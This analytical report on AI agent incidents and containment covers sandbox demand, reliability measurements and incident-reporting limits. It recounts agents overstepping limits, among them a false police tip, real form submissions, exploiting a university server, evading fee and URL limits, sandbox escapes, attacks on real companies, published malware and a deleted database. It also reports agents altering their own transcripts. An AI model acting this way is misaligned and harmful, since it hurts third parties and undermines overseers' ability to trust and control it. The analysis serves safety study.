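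Most of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) arose from work unrelated to hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The page did not describe a suspect, but Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

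According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the test's rules barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The rules did not mention forms. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank, and Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

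The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable and said its own safeguards did not make the fabricated tip any less serious.

In one evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

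Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes cases in which Claude got around website restrictions. Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran commands there to finish its calculations. Mythos 5 twice obtained data that normally required a fee, using access tokens that the websites sent to visitors. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a limit on address length in Anthropic's web tool. The limit was partly meant to block injection attacks.

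A proxy that let agents read web pages but not submit forms would have stopped the police tip and the government forms. It might not have stopped Mythos 5 from obtaining the paid data, because the model was only reading. Blocking those websites entirely would have worked but would also have prevented much of the legitimate task.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It had already done this for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It has also dropped some public tests and moved others offline. When Anthropic tried the new measures on the reported cases, they blocked every one, but this doesn't show how well they would handle new cases. In the report, Anthropic announces no change to web access in its products, whose users often need an agent that can submit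 a form.

### Which controls would have prevented the harm

The last three columns of the table estimate what would probably have prevented the harm. "Better-behaved" means more careful about instructions and other people's systems, not more capable.

| Case | Access the agent had | Boundary and outcome | Stronger isolation? | Narrower credentials? | Better-behaved model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
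| Replit agent deletes a database | Write access to live data | Written instruction; ignored | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview ends extra jobs | Permission to stop jobs | Written instruction; exceeded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox | Sandboxed computer | Sandbox; broken | Yes | Unclear | Only the public posts, since researchers ordered the escape |
| OpenAI model opens a pull request | Sandbox and Slack | Sandbox; broken | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
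| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Test machine with open internet | Network block; missing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 publishes malware | Test machine with open internet | Network block; missing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | Live websites | Written rules that did not cover forms | Yes, by blocking submissions | No | Probably |
| Mythos Preview runs commands on a university server | Live websites | The university's software; broken | Only by blocking the site | No | Yes |
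| Mythos 5 obtains paid data | Live websites | A fee; bypassed with tokens from the sites | Only by blocking the sites | Yes, if the sites had limited their tokens | Yes |

Models broke through a sandbox in only two of the nine cases. In two others, they didn't need to because the network block was missing, and in three the only limit was an instruction. In the remaining two, the model got around a restriction set by a website's owner. A stronger hypervisor would have made little difference in most of these cases. Testing the network connection before each exercise would have prevented two of the worst.

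In a review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the standard sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

The last column is the least useful for an operator. A careful enough model would have avoided nearly all of this harm, but Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could be so reckless. A more capable model can also do more harm if its judgement has not improved too. OpenAI's earlier models stayed inside the sandbox in the NanoGPT task because they could not find a way out and stopped looking.

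Anthropic could easily have given some of the missing instructions, such as telling Haiku not to submit forms and telling the hacking models which systems were in scope. But the Replit agent ignored a clear instruction from Lemkin, so where a mistake would do serious harm, an agent needs limited permissions as well as instructions.

### Limits of incident reports as evidence

Seven of the nine cases in the table come from Anthropic, which partly reflects how much the company publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the largest public collection, has the same imbalance. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions: 18 from METR's own tests, 2 shared anonymously by companies and 24 from public documents. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and the other 3 from a single OpenAI blog post.

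METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating because they were interesting, so the collection cannot show how common each kind of misconduct is. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the severity of the incidents, 7 of which came from its own system card. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies concealed or failed to notice.

In METR's collection, 25 incidents involved both exceeding the task's limits and some form of deception, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to enter the collection, so these findings are less reassuring than they appear. In the July intrusion, agents altered the output recorded in some of their own transcripts.

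Companies rarely publish the number of uneventful runs, so outsiders usually can't calculate a rate. Anthropic's July review, an exception, covered 141,006 runs and found 6 in which Claude broke into a real organisation, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six used the same scenario, so those four count as little more than one independent observation. Most of the 141,006 runs may also have had no open connection, so the figure does not measure how often Claude attacks when it has one. In the simulated PyPI exercise, where the conditions for an attack were present every time, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 80%.

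The July count was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that a broader search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other case of similar or greater severity. Nearly three weeks later, it discovered the false police tip. The tip was a milder case, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but a search for serious break-ins can easily miss other harm.

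Victims often cannot report an incident because they do not know it happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, and Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. An expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they missed or kept private.

Early accounts can also omit important facts. Anthropic's July report on the Opus 4.7 attack mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also changed the explanation of the cause, which affects what remedy seems appropriate. The July explanation suggested that the main task was to fix the test environments, but the September one also gave readers reason to worry about the model's training.

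Outsiders usually lack the information to settle such questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that aviation and healthcare collect detailed reports of accidents and near misses, while reports about AI agents rely largely on public information. Public information excludes the agent's reasoning and browsing history, which may contain private data. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour.

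Anthropic released the PyPI transcript so that others could check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which it did not get for most of its work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

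## Does the spread of these tools show that models are unreliable?

The growth of the sandbox market may partly reflect companies' distrust of their agents, but they would have some reasons to buy sandboxes even if models never made a mistake. Neither that growth nor incident reports can show how often agents go wrong.

### How far the tools have spread

E2B, which rents out Firecracker microVMs, reports that it passed 15 million sandboxes a month in 2025. *Česká firma má nakročeno k ovládnutí nové éry provozu aplikací*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, puts the running total at about half a billion in January 2026. E2B says the total reached one billion in June and two billion in October, an average of at least 200 million a month between those months, and is now more than three billion.

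These figures come from the seller and are totals of machines, not customers. When the total was about one billion, E2B said that more than 100,000 teams had run a sandbox, an average of roughly 10,000 sandboxes per team. People do not start that many by hand, so software must start most of them. E2B also reports that 94 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, have at least one account. A single employee can open an account, so this is weak evidence of how much those companies use the product.

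Daytona, a competitor, raised money in October 2026 at a $1 billion valuation. Its chief executive, Ivan Burazin, told Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, that the company's revenue run rate (current sales projected over a year) had grown 25-fold between January and September. In *Daytona's $1B Bet* (2026), an investor newsletter, Nexithon Technologies cautions that such growth means much less if it starts from a small base.

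In April 2026, the programmers' site Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about agents. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. The two groups of respondents may differ, since the share who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. Sixty percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval, but this figure doesn't measure sandbox use, because a permission prompt can also block such changes.

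Coding tools differ in whether they use a sandbox by default. Codex turns its sandbox on, Claude Code leaves it off until the user enables it, and Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine or a cloud sandbox whether or not the user asks. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that rates new software practices, calls sandboxing a sensible default in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), but rates it "Trial", one step below "Adopt".

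### Why customers want sandboxes

Much of the demand comes from training. According to Nexithon Technologies, about 70% of Daytona's revenue comes from post-training, in which developers improve an existing model, often by having it practise tasks. No second source confirms that figure, but Kahn reports that leading AI companies use Daytona's machines to have models repeat tasks during training and testing.

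Each practice attempt has to start from the same files and settings. Otherwise, one attempt may succeed only because an earlier one left something useful behind, and training would reward the wrong behaviour. Developers also run thousands of attempts at once, each on its own machine. They would need these machines even for a model that never did anything harmful.

But training sandboxes also restrain agents that misbehave. OpenAI's agents learned to exploit their surroundings during training, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. akingscote thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, but that tests of hacking ability need a system of controls, ideally built in-house. Training revenue therefore reflects both convenience and caution, and Daytona's figures do not separate the two.

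Companies that serve many customers need to isolate them from one another. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* quotes Figma, a design company that uses Cloudflare's containers to run untrusted code written by agents and users. A hostile user could write an attack without a model's help, so Figma would need this isolation even if its agent were perfect.

Software packages are another source of untrusted code. Anthropic notes that typical Claude Code users install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package, for example, outside systems installed it. A more careful agent might avoid some bad packages, but neither an agent nor a person can inspect everything that a large project downloads.

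Some customers simply want a computer for each agent. A cloud machine keeps working after the user closes a laptop, and Daytona can copy a running machine so that an agent can try two approaches at once. Burazin told Kahn that Muse, a personal agent from Meta, has a computer behind every chat. Cloudflare lists starting quickly, saving sessions and handling bursts of demand among the problems its product solves.

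Distrust of the model is also a reason these tools are spreading, and sellers emphasise it. Cloudflare states that agents cannot be trusted with credentials. In Tech.eu's *Daytona hits $1B valuation with $60M Series B for AI agent cloud* (2026), Burazin describes a future with thousands of "digital employees" that each need "a safe place to fail". Yet if the 70% figure is right, agents doing real work bring in less than a third of Daytona's revenue.

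Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* makes the case for distrusting agents by citing at least ten incidents involving six coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. Docker sells sandboxes, and its list does not show how many sessions ended without trouble. Ten public incidents in 16 months could mean that agents are quite reliable, that companies keep most incidents private, or both.

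### Consistency over repeated runs

Direct measurements are better evidence of reliability than sales. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks five times.

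Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by taking the share of runs that succeeded on each task, *p*, calculating (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give only 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the score measures consistency separately from ability, and the agent's users at least know what to expect.

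All the models had low consistency, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task. Some models also did worse when a request was reworded. Other aspects improved more, including how well a model's stated confidence matched its success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. This holds for their tests, but they used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and the 15 models they tested did not include more recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Inconsistent agents are also not always dangerous. For example, an agent that fails to find a fact in two runs out of five wastes time but does no damage.

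### Tasks done half the time and tasks done almost always

METR's time horizons measure how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives each task to an agent six times. It then fits a curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success at each task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five.

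In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* noted that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown more than sixfold and the 80% horizon two and a half times, so models' ability to complete long tasks some of the time seems to have improved much faster than their ability to complete them dependably.

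The shape of the fitted curve may explain part of that difference. METR's original method uses the equation

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length),

where *a* reflects the agent's ability and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. From this it follows that the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/*b*) times the 80% horizon. METR estimated *b* separately for each model, so a small error in *b* can change the gap a great deal.

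In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that using one value of *b* for every model predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. A shared *b* makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model, so METR's data do not establish that the gap has widened. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error in the calculation cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

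The gap is wide in any case, and an operator who leaves an agent unattended may need far more than 80% success. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If GPT-5's curve kept the same shape, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. That is a rough extrapolation, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

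An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knows which tasks fall in the first group can rely on the agent for those.

METR's latest listed estimate, from May 2026, is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's tasks are too easy to show how dependable the strongest current models are.

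### Harmful actions that nobody requested

Failed tasks and harmful actions need to be counted separately. Researchers have measured harmful actions in several ways, but none of these measurements shows how often agents take such actions in ordinary work.

| What researchers counted | How they measured it | Result | Why it is not an everyday rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules in simulated customer service | A language model checked transcripts for wrong charges, unauthorised changes and similar violations | Markedly fewer in the newest models | Only 26 tasks |
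| Reaching or looking outside a sandbox | Anthropic weakened the sandbox and put something useful outside | 21–32% of runs; about 2% or less when instructions described the rules | Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models |
| Break-ins at real organisations | Anthropic searched transcripts of its hacking tests | 6 in 141,006 runs | Many runs may have had no open connection |

The customer-service results from Rabanser and colleagues are the best evidence of improvement, but they cannot reliably reveal rare harm. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If a model did serious damage once in 1,000 runs on average, there would be about an 88% chance of seeing none in the test. Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

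The rate of harmful actions also depends on the whole product, not just the model. OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### Containment as a symptom of unreliable models

Engineers' own explanations support the view that the spread of these tools shows models are unreliable. Mehta and Agarwal designed the controls around Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent assuming that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, with or without an attacker. Companies have also tightened containment in response to misbehaviour. OpenAI moved its affected research into microVMs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations after Claude acted on real websites.

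E2B's monthly volume grew more than tenfold, although the newest models broke fewer rules in tests. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents also fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who said the same of security fell from 56% to 44%. If unreliability drives demand for these tools, we would expect operators to loosen their limits as models improve.

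That comparison does not refute the reading, because the number of agents grew too. A fairer test would track the share of agents that run in sandboxes and how much access each one has. Anthropic's experience fits the prediction on access, since it now routinely grants Claude permissions that it would have refused a year earlier, when failures were more common. So reliability affects how tightly at least one company limits its agents, but the number of sandboxes sold is a poor measure of reliability.

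The strength of a sandbox can also depend on the users rather than the model. Claude Code and Claude Cowork both run Claude models, but only Cowork, which serves office workers, requires isolation.

### Containment as ordinary least privilege

Organisations restrict even the people and software they trust. A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer without suspecting either of them. Amazon ran customers' programs in Firecracker microVMs years before coding agents became common, although most of those programs were neither faulty nor malicious. On this reading, sandboxing an agent is a routine precaution, like not giving an accountant the keys to the server room, and does not show that the agent is unreliable.

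Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, applies this argument to agents that a company builds for one task and shares among its staff. The tools these agents call are typical web services, so the company can protect them with its existing security policies. Octopus Deploy thinks the word "sandbox" has little meaning for these agents.

If least privilege explains why people contain agents, we would expect an agent to face about the same limits as a person or program with the same job, and to keep those limits however reliable it becomes. The history of the tools supports this explanation, as does the continuing need to keep customers separate from one another.

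Least privilege explains why coding agents have some limits, but not why they may face stricter limits than the developers who use them. A developer who installs an unknown package directly on a laptop may put an agent that installs the same package inside a container. Octopus Deploy recommends isolating personal agents so that a company can trust the user more than the agent. This stricter treatment reflects a specific worry about the agent, which may be reasonable even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the developer, because a stranger's comment can redirect an agent much more easily.

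### Containment as a response to capability and access

These tools may also be spreading because agents can do more damage than before, even though they fail less often. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. The company expects that it will become appropriate to release similarly capable models more widely as safeguards mature and defenders strengthen important systems.

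Risk can grow even as models become more reliable, because the expected number of harmful actions is the rate per action multiplied by the number of actions.

| | Harmful-action rate | Actions per day | Expected harmful actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| After | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

The model has become ten times more reliable, but the company now expects ten times as many harmful actions. To stay at one a day, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. If each harmful action can also do five times as much damage because the agent has wider access, the expected damage rises fiftyfold. Containment limits the damage each harmful action can do. A sandbox that cut the average damage by 98% would return the expected total to its original level.

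If this reading is right, operators will tighten limits when they give agents more work, more ability or more access, even if error rates fall. The decision on Mythos Preview fits this pattern. But OpenAI's containment had not kept up with its models' abilities before the attack on Hugging Face.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists a mismatch between safeguards and a model's capability or autonomy as a hazard in its own right. The paper examines AI developers' published safety frameworks and related reports and laws. These documents describe sandboxes and access controls but do not specify who writes the rules that the controls enforce. They also name somebody who may expand a model's use, but nobody with equal authority to reduce it. Developers may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders cannot check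 whether anybody adjusts the limits as models change.

The capability reading is a better account of what operators should do than of what they have always done. Reliability also still matters under this reading, because if the rate of harmful actions were zero, more actions or more potential damage per action would not increase the expected harm.

### Containment as a substitute for human approval

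Some buyers want sandboxes so that they can stop watching their agents. Jia, Sekaran and Karia (2026) write in *Docker Sandboxes* that developers who use agents merge roughly 60% more code changes, but that the gains come only when agents run autonomously. They work for the seller, and the 60% may partly reflect which developers choose to use agents. Mehta and Agarwal similarly argue, from running their own product, that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time.

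Anthropic likewise says that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and it publishes a container setup for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. A better model might increase these buyers' demand for sandboxes, because longer and more ambitious tasks would become worth delegating.

If sandboxes replace approval, users who adopt them should see fewer permission requests and leave agents unattended for longer. Claude Code's sandbox did remove most permission requests, but the evidence on unattended work is mixed. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, but it is unclear how many of those run in a sandbox. Users who skip both the checks and the sandbox would be accepting more risk to give agents more autonomy.

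Models are imperfect on this reading too, since people would not need to approve the actions of an agent that was always right. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how it is supervised. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable if it runs unsupervised.

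The spread of sandboxes is weak evidence that models are unreliable. Much of the demand comes from training models, keeping customers separate from one another, and convenience. Better models can also increase demand by making autonomous work more attractive. Direct measurements of reliability support the narrower conclusion that agents are still too inconsistent to receive broad access without limits or supervision.

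### What could make containment unnecessary

If agents worked in sandboxes, a long period without damage would not show that containment is unnecessary, because the sandboxes may have prevented the damage. Operators would have to count what the agents attempted. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers repeat each task, record how many prohibited actions an agent attempted and how many the controls blocked, and set minimum standards before the tests begin. The strongest evidence against the need for containment would be logs from ordinary work in which agents attempted nothing harmful.

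One company's logs might have to cover years. If no harmful attempt occurs in *n* independent actions, an operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day would therefore need about 110 million actions without a harmful attempt, or three years of logs, to show that it should expect less than one such attempt a year. Developers replace their models every few months, and results from an old model may not apply to a new one. A hundred similar companies could pool their records and finish in 11 days, but only if their agents did comparable work and their failures were independent.

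The tests would also need to include agents that do not know about the controls. An agent whose instructions describe its sandbox may look safer in the logs than it would be elsewhere.

Evidence of this kind could justify removing limits that guard only against a model's own mistakes, such as a rule that keeps an agent from deleting the wrong files. Prompt injection is harder to rule out, because attackers choose the text and can change their methods after the tests. An agent's safe handling of millions of ordinary documents would be little evidence that it could resist the next deliberate attack.

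Even a perfectly reliable model would not be enough to protect against some threats. A hostile customer can run their own attack code on a shared server, and a malicious package can act as soon as it is installed. A thief with a stolen login, or an employee misled by a phishing email, can give an agent harmful orders that look legitimate.
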